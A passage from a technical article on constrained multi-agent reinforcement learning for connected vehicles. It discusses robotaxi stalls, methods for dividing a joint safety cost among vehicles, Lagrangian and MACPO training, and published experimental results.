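Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has per vehicle, so the following numbers are invented. Ten workers who each need 30 s per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If each vehicle in a fleet of 800 requests help once every 32 minutes, the fleet produces 25 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by five vehicles a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 vehicles are waiting, and the last one will wait nearly 14 minutes. A cost on each vehicle's own behaviour would miss this backlog, because it would register only one reasonable request per vehicle about every half hour.

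Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that the difficulty came from the scale of the blackout combined with the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The company's remedies work on the fleet as a whole. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, and Waymo can mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. This also means fewer human checks at junctions without signals, and the filing gives no figures on how that affects collision risk.

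Large stoppages happened again in 2026, with different causes. On 31 March, robotaxis of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8.57 p.m., found no injuries and suspected a system failure. According to Reuters (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 robotaxis had stopped. The Wuhan stoppage resembles fleet C, where one fault disables many vehicles at once, more than a build-up of separate cautious decisions.

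After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July, dozens of Waymos stalled in gridlock. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several had run out of battery, so caution does not explain all of the stalls. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the vehicles had blocked key streets and trapped public shuttle buses. He asked for new standards requiring companies to prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy.

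KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) also quotes Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, on Waymos traveling in a long line. If the first one doesn't know what to do, he said, those behind it stop too and the line blocks the road. A count of stopped vehicles would include every car in the line, but the cars behind can't drive on until the first one does.

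## Sharing a joint cost among the vehicles

When a line of stalled taxis blocks a road, a joint cost assigns one number to the whole line, although only the first taxi can clear the road. Before training on that number, an engineer has to decide how much of it each vehicle's policy receives. Cost attribution divides the joint cost according to how much each vehicle influenced it.

Joint costs are easier to handle when they are sums over pairs of vehicles. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train shared estimates of reward and cost that apply to any pair of agents. The agents then exchange messages to find actions that suit all the pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but the number of trained models stays the same. This approach suits collisions but not a limit on the number of vehicles in a junction,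 because whether a third vehicle exceeds the limit depends on both of the others. Amaya-Corredor et al. also warn that agents can still jointly break a global limit when each adjusts its own multiplier.

### When everybody pays the same

Suppose connected vehicles 1, 2 and 3 enter the example crossing at the same time. Vehicle 1 drives from west to east, while vehicles 2 and 3 come from the north and south. Vehicle 1's route crosses the other two routes, which don't cross each other. The joint cost is 1 because vehicles on conflicting routes are in the crossing together, and splitting it equally gives each vehicle a share of one third.

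Splitting the cost equally would work with unlimited data. Each vehicle's policy makes its random choices independently, so over many episodes the other vehicles' effects cancel out, leaving only the vehicle's own effect. Over a limited number of episodes, they don't fully cancel. An equal split also assigns vehicle 3 a share of the cost when it is already driving away from the crossing and vehicles 1 and 2 conflict behind it, which discourages it from driving away.

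*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates the danger of an equal penalty with an example in which three robots push a large payload towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. Penalising all three equally discourages the two correct pushes as well as the wrong one, and the robots deadlock.

Equal treatment also slowed vehicles down in a merging experiment. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) simulated connected and human-driven vehicles at a motorway on-ramp. Each connected vehicle has its own cost and limit, so there is no joint cost to divide. But when a policy update would break the limits, training requires the vehicles to reduce their predicted risk. *CARGO* compared treating all vehicles equally with requiring larger reductions from those that had added more avoidable risk. An episode counts as a success if no vehicles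 collide and every ramp vehicle merges.

| Traffic | Who must reduce risk | Success | Crashes | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | by responsibility | 88.0% | 2.0% | 24.9 m/s |
| Light | all equally | 59.3% | 7.0% | 16.2 m/s |
| Medium | by responsibility | 50.7% | 2.7% | 22.8 m/s |
| Medium | all equally | 49.7% | 5.3% | 16.7 m/s |
| Dense | by responsibility | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 m/s |
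| Dense | all equally | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 m/s |

Equal requirements cut the average speed by 27% to 37% without making traffic safer. The difference in crashes in dense traffic is small compared with the spread between test runs, so the evidence for the loss of speed is stronger. Even with unequal requirements, about 64% of the episodes in dense traffic ended without a crash but with some ramp vehicles still not merged, compared with 80% with equal requirements.

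### Other ways to divide the same conflict

The conflict between vehicles 1, 2 and 3 comes out differently under each rule:

| Rule | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Right of way, if vehicle 1 has priority | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Counterfactual: what if this vehicle had waited? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Right of way takes little computation and is easy to explain. A fixed order of priority can also make learning steadier, and *XP-MARL* (2024) uses priorities among learning agents to handle changes in each agent's surroundings as the others learn. But right of way assigns vehicle 1 no cost here, so it has no incentive to brake, although it could have prevented both conflicts. Priority also depends on the situation. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) gives the example of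 a blocked road, where a car may have good reason to move briefly into the oncoming lane.

A vehicle's counterfactual share is the difference its action made to the joint cost. To compute it, the engineer replays the step with that vehicle waiting and the others acting as before. If vehicle 1 waits, the cost falls from 1 to 0, so its share is 1. If vehicle 2 waits, vehicles 1 and 3 still conflict, so the cost stays at 1 and vehicle 2's share is 0.

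These shares don't generally add up to the joint cost. If only vehicles 1 and 2 enter, either could have prevented the conflict by waiting, so each has a share of 1 and the total is 2. If four vehicles enter a junction with room for two, one vehicle waiting still leaves three inside, which is too many, so every share is 0. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes both faults in a version that compares each agent's policy with the best it could have followed while the others kept theirs. The total blame can exceed the improvement the group could have made, but agents receive very little blame when several must change their policies together.

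The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, always adds up. It imagines the vehicles joining one at a time and charges each for the cost it adds, averaged over every possible order. With $v(C)$ for the cost when only the vehicles in group $C$ enter and the rest wait, the share of vehicle $i$ among $n$ vehicles is

$$
\phi_i=\sum_{C\ \text{without}\ i}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big] .
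$$

Three vehicles can join in six orders. Vehicle 1 creates the first conflict in four of them, and vehicles 2 and 3 in one each, so their shares of the joint cost are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In the junction with four vehicles and room for two, each vehicle's share is a quarter.

The number of groups doubles with every extra vehicle, from 16 groups for four vehicles to over a million for twenty. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which concerns teams of language models, describes Shapley methods as principled but often too computationally demanding. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) keeps each replay consistent with the recorded episode. In traffic, the random behaviour of an unconnected vehicle would otherwise differ between the replay and the original, and the difference could change a vehicle's share of the cost.

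Han, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Shapley Value-Based Reward Reallocation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the Shapley value to connected vehicles. They trained a network to estimate the value of any group and tested it with 30 simulated vehicles on a three-lane motorway. The vehicles averaged 66.1 mph with this method and 64.1 mph with a counterfactual method, although the Shapley method took longer to converge in training.

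The experiment provides little evidence about safety costs, because it divided a reward for speed and comfort. A group's reward was also the sum of its members' rewards, so each vehicle's Shapley share was its own reward and there was no joint effect to divide. A collision cost is not such a sum, because it takes two vehicles to produce it.

Shapley shares can also create bad incentives. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that an agent can receive a larger Shapley share of the blame after switching to a policy that improves the group's result. Their counterfactual measure avoids this problem. Equal shares also avoid it and add up to the joint cost, but when one vehicle improves, all the others benefit just as much.

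### How SafeDiSTL measures influence

The alternative to replaying whole actions is to calculate how much a small change in each action would change the cost. This is a derivative, so the cost must vary smoothly with the vehicles' movements. A cost that is only 0 or 1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so Zheng and colleagues start from a rule written in signal temporal logic. The rule's robustness measures how far the vehicles are from breaking it.

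The rule applies to the joint state of all vehicles and requires every margin to stay at or above zero throughout the episode. A margin could be the distance between two vehicles minus the required clearance, or the free space left in a junction. As with a single vehicle, the robustness $\rho$ is the smallest margin at any step, and the episode's cost is the size of the worst violation.

Training needs a cost at each step, so the method charges only when the worst violation grows. With $c_t$ for the violation after step $t$ and $M_{t-1}$ for the worst one so far, the charge is

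$$
\Delta c_t=\max(0,\ c_t-M_{t-1}) .
$$

Suppose the vehicles fall short of a required gap by 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 m in four successive steps. The charges are 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0, which add up to the worst violation, 0.8. The sum has no discount, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. Because the cost depends only on the peak, staying at 0.8 m for the rest of the episode would add nothing.

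The next step is to measure each vehicle's sensitivity, which is the size of the change in robustness for a small change in its action $a_{i,t}$:

$$
z_{i,t}=\left\lVert\frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}}\right\rVert .
$$

The calculation holds the other recorded actions fixed and follows the action's effect through the simulator to the end of the recorded episode, so it includes delayed effects. An extra 1 m/s² of braking for 0.1 s moves a car by only about 1 cm in the next tenth of a second, but by about 20 cm after two seconds. The tilde marks a smoothed version of the robustness. The exact minimum depends on a single margin at a single moment, so its derivative could ignore a second violation that was almost as bad. The method uses the smoothed version only for the derivatives and calculates the cost itself from the exact robustness.

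Dividing each sensitivity by the total gives the vehicle's weight at that step, and the weight sets its share of the charge:

$$
w_{i,t}=\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},\qquad \tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t} .
$$

If the increase of 0.6 from the example is shared among three vehicles with sensitivities of 4, 1 and 1, their weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Multiplying the increase by each weight and by the number of vehicles, $N = 3$, gives costs of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The factor $N$ keeps the mean cost equal to the original increase of 0.6, which is also the cost each vehicle would have under equal shares. If all the sensitivities are close to zero, the method uses equal shares instead.

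Each vehicle's policy then learns from the shared reward and its own share of the cost, weighted by the multiplier $\lambda$. The multiplier itself depends only on the undivided cost. With $\hat C$ for the average joint cost of recent episodes, $d$ for the cost limit and $\eta$ for a step size, the update is

$$
\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,\frac{\hat C-d}{d},
$$

kept between zero and a chosen maximum. If the average worst violation is 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, the multiplier rises by $0.6\eta$, whoever paid for the violations. No division of the cost can therefore make the group appear to meet its limit. The formula divides by $d$, so the limit has to be above zero. Individual constraints, such as a robot's own clearance from obstacles, keep separate costs and multipliers, and a small share of the joint cost doesn't excuse a vehicle from them.

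Shares that add up to the joint cost can still give a biased estimate of the update for that cost, according to Zheng and colleagues. Equal shares give an update that is correct on average but noisy. Shares based on each vehicle's influence reduce the noise but may introduce a systematic error. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* describes designing local costs that provably agree with global safety as a hard open problem.

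### Metering traffic between seven regions

The experiment closest to road traffic has six outer regions around a shared core. An agent for each outer region decides how much traffic bound for each destination to let into the core. The simulation models traffic only as flows between regions, so it has no individual vehicles, gaps between them or collisions.

The joint constraint is a limit of about 8,786 vehicles in the core, the same form as a limit on vehicles in a junction. By the paper's formula, the flow through the core rises with the number of vehicles to a peak of about 6.3 vehicles per second at 3,400 vehicles, then falls to one per second at the limit. A policy can therefore stay within the limit while the core is badly jammed. Demand averages nearly 19 vehicles per second, three times the peak flow, so the agents have to hold many vehicles back.

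Each episode covers two hours. Zheng and colleagues trained every method six times and tested each policy in 1,000 scenarios. They compared SafeDiSTL with an unconstrained policy and with two constrained methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, by Gu, Kuba and colleagues. They also tested a version of their own method with equal shares and the same cost on the worst violation. The figures are percentages of the unconstrained policy's results.

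| Method | Completed trips | Vehicle-hours in the core | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MACPO | 47.6% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Equal shares, same cost | 78.6% | 7.9% | 0.5% |

SafeDiSTL completed at least 50% more trips than either constrained baseline, with almost no time above the limit. But the version with equal shares completed even more, so the gain over the baselines in this task can't come from sharing the cost according to influence. It more likely comes from applying the cost to the worst violation instead of every violating step. With equal shares and a cost at every violating step, the completion rate fell to 38.8% and varied widely between training runs. The baselines also trained a separate network for each agent, while SafeDiSTL and its equal-share version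 trained one network for all six.

When the researchers adjusted the multiplier with Adam, a common algorithm that adapts its step sizes, the equal-share policy spent as much time above the limit as the unconstrained one. They didn't report results for SafeDiSTL with Adam, so we can't tell from this comparison whether unequal shares would have helped.

Equal shares probably work here because the agents' actions are alike. A vehicle takes up the same amount of room in the core whichever region it comes from, and every agent can help by admitting fewer vehicles.

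### Tasks where the agents need to act differently

In the transport task, three simulated robots push a package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles. A run is a safe success if the package arrives without coming too close to an obstacle.

| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
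| Equal shares, same cost | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% | 16.2% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle, the equal-share version kept the package clear in 74% of runs but delivered it in only 0.5%. This is the deadlock expected from the payload example. Using Adam raised its safe success rate to 5.6%, still far below SafeDiSTL's. This comparison does isolate the effect of unequal shares, which is large.

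SafeDiSTL still failed in nearly two-thirds of runs with one obstacle and in more than 96% with three. With three obstacles, it kept the package clear in only 17% of runs. The equal-share version did so in 62%, because it hardly ever reached the goal.

In the navigation task, four agents must pass through two gaps in rows of obstacles while staying close enough to communicate. The agents reached the goal without breaking the communication rule in 43.9% of runs with SafeDiSTL, 32.8% with MAPPO-Lagrangian, 4.4% with MACPO, and 2.6% with the equal-share version. But agents using SafeDiSTL broke the communication rule in 45% of runs, slightly more often than those using MAPPO-Lagrangian.

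Limiting how many vehicles may enter a junction resembles the metering task, so equal shares may be good enough. Avoiding a collision between two of the four vehicles at the crossing is more like moving the package, because one vehicle may have to brake while another clears the junction. Shares by influence look most useful in that case, although none of the three tasks involves cars at a crossing.

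The method also needs a differentiable simulator, and derivatives may be hard to obtain when objects make contact. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation, which takes more computing. They didn't test the method on real robots or vehicles.

### Influence and blame

The sensitivity measures the size of an action's influence, not its direction. Suppose one car follows an identical car too closely, and the rule requires a longer gap. Extra acceleration by the rear car shortens the later gap, and the same acceleration by the front car lengthens it by the same amount. The two sensitivities are equal, so each car is assigned half of the joint cost. If the front car was pulling away, half of the cost is assigned to an action that helped.

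Even a directional measure of influence would show only which vehicles could have changed the outcome. Assigning blame also requires a standard for what each vehicle should have done. At the crossing, vehicle 1 has the most influence because it could have prevented both conflicts by waiting. But if it had the right of way, vehicles 2 and 3 are to blame. Influence may still be the more useful basis for sharing the cost in training, but an insurer or a court would need to know who was at fault.

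Triantafyllou and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly. They aim to evaluate agents' contributions fairly, rather than to help the agents learn. The total they divide among the agents is the gap between the group's actual performance and the best it could have achieved. They also propose that an agent shouldn't receive more blame merely because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave, a principle they take from criminal law.

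Teng and colleagues use a standard that an engineer can compute during training. They predict several possible futures for each action a vehicle could take, and average the costs of the worst quarter. A vehicle is responsible for the amount by which the cost of its chosen action exceeds the average cost under a more cautious version of its own policy. If cutting in gives the car behind a predicted cost of 3, and the cautious policy averages 1, the vehicle is responsible for 2. This amount doesn't fall if the same manoeuvre makes a third car safer.

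The predictions in the experiment cover only one second, much less than a car at motorway speed needs to stop. The standard also depends on the current policy. If every action the policy is likely to choose is reckless, the cautious version will be fairly reckless too, and the vehicle's measured responsibility will be small.

Shares can also be learned from recorded driving. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) infers how unequally drivers share the work of avoiding each other, for use in run-time control. In *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024), two cars' shares add up to one and swap when the cars swap places, which keeps the model from favouring a car for reasons unrelated to the traffic. Learned shares reflect what drivers usually do, so an aggressive driver whom others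 avoid would appear to have little responsibility.

The unconnected vehicle at the crossing has no learned policy, so SafeDiSTL would divide the whole cost among the four connected vehicles, in proportion to how much each one's actions could have changed the violation. They would receive this cost even if the unconnected vehicle caused the violation by running a red light and hitting vehicle 2. The undivided cost also raises the multiplier, which makes all four more cautious in later training.

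## Training policies under the constraints

Training has to find policies that achieve a high reward while keeping costs within their limits. One approach subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. Another restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit.

### The multiplier, one update at a time

In the Lagrangian method, the policies learn from the reward minus the cost times a multiplier $\lambda$. After each round of episodes, the update rule given earlier adds $\eta(\hat J_c-d)$ to $\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $\hat J_c$ is the measured average cost, and $d$ is the limit. The rule does not let $\lambda$ fall below zero.

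Suppose the limit is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the multiplier starts at 0. Measured costs of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 then give these updates:

| Round | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | Change | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.60 |

A manoeuvre that adds 1 to the reward and 2 to the expected cost is worth $1-0.4\times2=0.2$ after the first round and $-0.2$ after the second. Training therefore encourages the manoeuvre at first and then discourages it.

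Gu and colleagues explain why a rising price can enforce a limit. With $J_r$ for the average reward and $J_c$ for the average cost, the method looks for

$$
\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big].
$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, raising the multiplier lowers its score without bound. If it meets the limit, its lowest score is its reward, reached at $\lambda=0$. The policy with the highest worst-case score must therefore meet the limit, provided that some policy can. In practice, the program adjusts the multiplier by one small step per round instead of finding the worst one, so the policies can exceed the limit until the multiplier is large enough.

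### Why cost and reward can swing

In the example, the multiplier is still rising in the third round, although the cost has already dropped by 70%. The multiplier peaks at about the time the cost falls below the limit, and by then it may be much higher than necessary.

Suppose that taking more risk adds 0.2 in reward per unit of cost. Training then favours caution whenever the multiplier is above 0.2. The multiplier is 0.60 after the fourth round, and since the cost can't be negative, it can fall by at most $0.1\times1=0.1$ per round. The vehicles therefore become more cautious for at least another four rounds and lose reward. Once the multiplier is below 0.2, training favours risk again and the cost starts to rise. The multiplier keeps falling until the cost passes 1, so it is at its lowest when the next violation begins.

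A simplified model shows that these swings need not die out. Let $C$ be the cost, $b$ the reward gained per unit of cost, and $k$ the speed at which the policy responds. In continuous time, measured in rounds,

$$
\frac{dC}{dt}=k\,(b-\lambda),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta\,(C-d),
\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d^2C}{dt^2}=-k\eta\,(C-d).
$$

This is the equation of a frictionless pendulum making small swings. With $k=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the cost swings around the limit about once every 20 rounds. In real training, the swings are often damped somewhat because each further unit of risk tends to earn less reward. Delayed or noisy cost measurements can make the swings larger. A common remedy is to change the multiplier much more slowly than the policy, but then a policy that starts out unsafe stays unsafe for longer.

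The multiplier falls very slowly when the limit is small. With a limit of 0.01 and the same step size, it can fall by only 0.001 per round, so going from 0.60 to 0.20 takes at least 400 rounds. SafeDiSTL avoids this by dividing the difference between the cost and the limit by the limit, which also makes every rise larger.

In the pendulum model, the average cost over a full swing equals the limit, but half of the policies during the swing exceed it. If training stops at an arbitrary round, the saved policy may be one of these. The engineer therefore has to measure the saved policy's cost on new episodes instead of relying on the average over the last part of training.

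### Updating the vehicles in turn

If four vehicles all change their policies at once, each one adapts to the others' old behaviour. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoid this by updating the vehicles one after another, in a new random order each round. Both methods are now old, but researchers still compare newer ones with them.

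When its turn to update comes, a vehicle uses the episodes that all the vehicles drove with their old policies, and the program reweights these to account for the policies already updated. Suppose vehicle 1 used to yield 40% of the time in some situation and now yields 60% of the time. In vehicle 2's update, the steps in that situation where vehicle 1 yielded count 1.5 times as much towards the reward estimate, and the steps where it didn't yield count two-thirds as much. This lets vehicle 2 learn to drive with vehicle 1's new policy without any new episodes.

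In MACPO, each vehicle looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that keeps its own estimated costs within their limits and stays close to its old policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the new policy differs from the old one. It is zero when both choose every action with the same probability and grows as they differ. If the update still produces a policy that exceeds a cost limit, a recovery step ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

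MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the cost conditions with multipliers and the closeness condition with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20% from its previous value. This is simpler to compute, but it makes the limit soft. Gu and colleagues took five optimisation steps per update and acknowledge that this can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training.

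The published pseudocode resets the multiplier to zero in every update, but the list of settings gives a coefficient of 0.78 and a step size of 0.001. If the multiplier instead starts at 0.78 each time, five steps of that size would probably change it little, and the method would behave much like one with a fixed penalty.

### What the guarantee covers

Gu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, the reward never falls from one round to the next and every vehicle's cost stays within its limit. The proof uses a bound on the new cost of vehicle $i$:

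$$
J^i_{\text{new}}\ \le\ J^i_{\text{old}}+L^i+\nu\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^h,
\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.
$$

Here $L^i$ is the estimated change in cost if only vehicle $i$ adopts its new policy. $D^h$ is the largest divergence between vehicle $h$'s old and new policies in any state, and $A_{\max}$ is the most that a single action can raise or lower the expected cost. The last term allows for the effects that the vehicles' policy changes have on one another. Each vehicle must limit its own change so that enough of this allowance remains for the others.

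The reserve permits only tiny policy changes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $A_{\max}=1$, $\nu$ is 39,600. If a vehicle's cost is 0.5 below its limit, the divergences of all the vehicles may add up to only about 0.000013. If only one vehicle's policy changes, and it chooses between two equally likely actions, the probability of one action can rise from 50% to about 50.25%. In most of their experiments, Gu and colleagues allowed an average divergence of 0.0065 per agent, which would let that probability rise to about 56%.

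The practical version of MACPO drops the reserve from the cost condition. Suppose that, in a situation where entering the crossing together is dangerous, vehicles 1 and 2 each enter independently 10% of the time. They then enter together 1% of the time, below the limit of 1.5%. If vehicle 1 raises its rate to 13% while vehicle 2 stays at 10%, the joint rate is 1.3%, which is acceptable. Vehicle 2 can also raise its rate to 13%, because its cost estimate still uses vehicle 1's old rate. After both updates, they enter together 1.69% of the time, which exceeds the limit.

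Other parts of the proof fail in practice. It requires exact estimates of reward and cost in every state, but the program approximates both with neural networks and a limited sample. The algorithm also replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and averages the divergence over sampled states instead of taking the largest value. The proof needs a starting policy that meets the limits, and an untrained driving policy probably won't. Even if the full guarantee held, it would cover only the average discounted cost.

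In the original experiments, different agents controlled different body parts of simulated robots. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both reduced the cost to nearly zero, and MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. MACPO did less well in later comparisons. Li and Azizan used the published settings and found that it struggled to avoid violations even on the simplest of their three robots.

### A leader and a follower

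Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, applied constrained training to simulated cars. One car is the leader and the other the follower. The leader chooses its policy on the assumption that the follower will respond in its own best interest:

$$
\max_{\pi_1} J_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\ \text{ with } G_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\le d_1,
\qquad
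\pi_2^*=\arg\max_{\pi_2} J_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)\ \text{ with } G_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)\le d_2,
$$

where $J$ is a car's reward, $G$ its cost and $d$ its limit. The follower's policy takes the leader's chosen action as an input, and then both cars act at the same moment. On a road, the leader would have to send that action in time.

Each car earned a reward of 2 for keeping its speed between 8 and 12. The first car across the finish line received 10 and the second received 5, except on the racetrack, which had no finish line. A collision had a cost of 5. For tasks with five possible actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, the method compares all 25 combinations of the two cars' actions and picks the one that is best for the leader among those that meet the limits. For continuous throttle and steering, it trains networks using multipliers that change more slowly than the policies.

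| Scenario | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | leader and follower without constraints | no collisions after training settled, against about 10% |
| Roundabout | the same | higher reward and fewer collisions |
| Intersection without signals | the same, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian | reward close to MACPO's, slightly safer |
| Racetrack | the same, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian | several times the reward |

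The merge result mainly supports the use of constraints, since both methods had a leader and a follower. At the intersection, where one car drove north and the other east, the comparison with MACPO is better evidence for the value of the two roles, but the difference was small. The racetrack result was much stronger. Zheng and Gu attribute it to the follower knowing the leader's action, which let it react sooner. This information may therefore matter more than the training method, and giving MACPO the same information would help separate the two effects.

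The convergence proof covers only the version with a short list of actions. It assumes that training visits every combination of state and action infinitely often and that a safe action exists in every state. The second assumption fails when a car is too close to an obstacle to stop or swerve.

Zheng and Gu tested only two cars. They suggest extending the method to several leaders and followers, or to a chain in which each car responds to all those before it. In a chain at the example crossing, vehicle 4 would have to wait for three messages before choosing its action. If each vehicle had five possible actions, there would be 625 combinations to compare for four vehicles and about 95 trillion for twenty. The unconnected vehicle doesn't fit the role of leader or follower, because it neither announces its actions nor receives other vehicles'.

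### Learning where safety is possible

The methods described so far start from a cost limit, whereas Li and Azizan require the safety margin to stay at or above zero at all times. They first learn the states from which the vehicles can meet this requirement. Each vehicle has a safety policy, trained only to keep the lowest future margin as high as possible, and a task policy, trained on the reward.

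Training computes the safety value $V_h$, the discounted worst margin described earlier, from the margin $h$ in a state and the value of the next state $x'$:

$$
V_h(x)=\gamma_h\min\{h(x),\,V_h(x')\}.
$$

The states with a value of at least zero form the region from which the vehicles can stay safe indefinitely. Inside this region, a task policy may take any action that keeps the next state in the region. The vehicles can then always switch to their safety policies if continuing with the task policy would be dangerous.

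The vehicles again update in turn. With five actions each, four vehicles compare 20 options per state instead of 625 combinations. Each vehicle must choose an action that, combined with the others' latest choices, keeps the next state inside the region. The vehicles that update after it can therefore always keep their old actions. The region never shrinks during training, and the policies eventually reach a point where no vehicle can improve the result alone.

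That point may not be the best one. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow street, too late to brake, and can pass only if both move to their right. The method updates one car at a time, so it finds no improvement and treats the state as unsafe, although a joint manoeuvre would avoid the collision. Li and Azizan accept this limitation in order to handle many agents.

The guarantee applies to a version that computes exact values for a finite set of states and actions. In continuous control, the safe actions can't be listed, so the method uses neural networks and a multiplier for each agent. The multiplier is adjusted according to the average safety value over the sampled states inside the estimated region. Large margins in many states can therefore offset negative values in a few, which partly reintroduces the averaging that the theory was meant to avoid.

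Li and Azizan tested this version in six tasks with simulated robots, training it five times on each. It earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with as few or fewer violations. Part of the gain may come from its underlying learning algorithm, which reuses old data, unlike those behind the two older methods. For one robot, Li and Azizan had to raise the multiplier's step size for both their method and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

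### More vehicles than in training

A fixed-size network trained on four vehicles can't take in data from a fifth. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) addresses this with a graph network called SS-MARL. Each agent weights messages from the agents and obstacles within range by importance, then combines them into a summary of the same length however many there are. Passing messages several times also brings in information from agents further away.

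The policy updates follow MACPO, with a new recovery step for agents that break several limits at once. The step gives each broken limit a weight that grows exponentially with the excess, and gives no weight to limits the agent meets. If one cost is 2 above its limit and another is 1 above, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. As with other combined costs, the result depends on the units used for each cost.

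The main experiments use simulated particles rather than cars, although Du and colleagues also ran the method on small wheeled robots. Each particle has to reach its own goal without colliding, and the limit is one collision per agent in a 100-step episode. The table shows results from 100 tests with policies trained for three, six and nine agents. The collision figures are the published costs divided by the number of agents, a calculation consistent with the statement that SS-MARL met its limit with nine agents.

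| Method | Collisions per agent (3, 6, 9 agents) | Episodes in which all arrived (3, 6, 9 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, one shared policy | 0.69, 0.69, 0.78 | 100%, 93%, 3% |
| SS-MARL, separate policies | 1.30, 1.08, 0.94 | 100%, 38%, 0% |
| Graph network with a collision penalty | 1.31, 1.94, 1.56 | 98%, 52%, 0% |
| MACPO, one shared policy | 2.57, 3.92, 4.24 | 87%, 0%, 0% |

SS-MARL with a shared policy was the only method that stayed within the limit in all three settings. It still had about two collisions per episode with three agents, and the 100% success rate includes arrivals in episodes with collisions. In a separate test with two agents, the cost during training settled near the limit, whether it was set at 1 or 6. An agent that can gain reward by colliding tends to collide about as often as the limit allows, so starting with a loose limit risks more collisions.

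MACPO's cost was only slightly higher than SS-MARL's during training but several times higher in the tests, a gap that would have been hard to predict from its training curves.

Du and colleagues also tested the policy trained with three agents on groups of up to 96, without further training. All agents arrived in more than 90% of the episodes, and the average stayed below five collisions per agent. These episodes lasted 200 steps, which helps explain why the policy did so much better than the one trained and tested with nine agents for 100 steps. The result shows that the policy can still navigate in larger groups, but an average below five collisions doesn't establish that it can still meet a limit of one.

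Newer work hasn't solved the problem for cars. SafeDiSTL's tests included no individual cars. In the 2026 intersection study that adjusted its safety condition for uncertainty, the ordinary multiplier method still had many violations.

### Signs of trouble in a training run

Total reward and average cost can both look acceptable while a run is going wrong, so the engineer also needs to record the multipliers and each vehicle's reward and cost.

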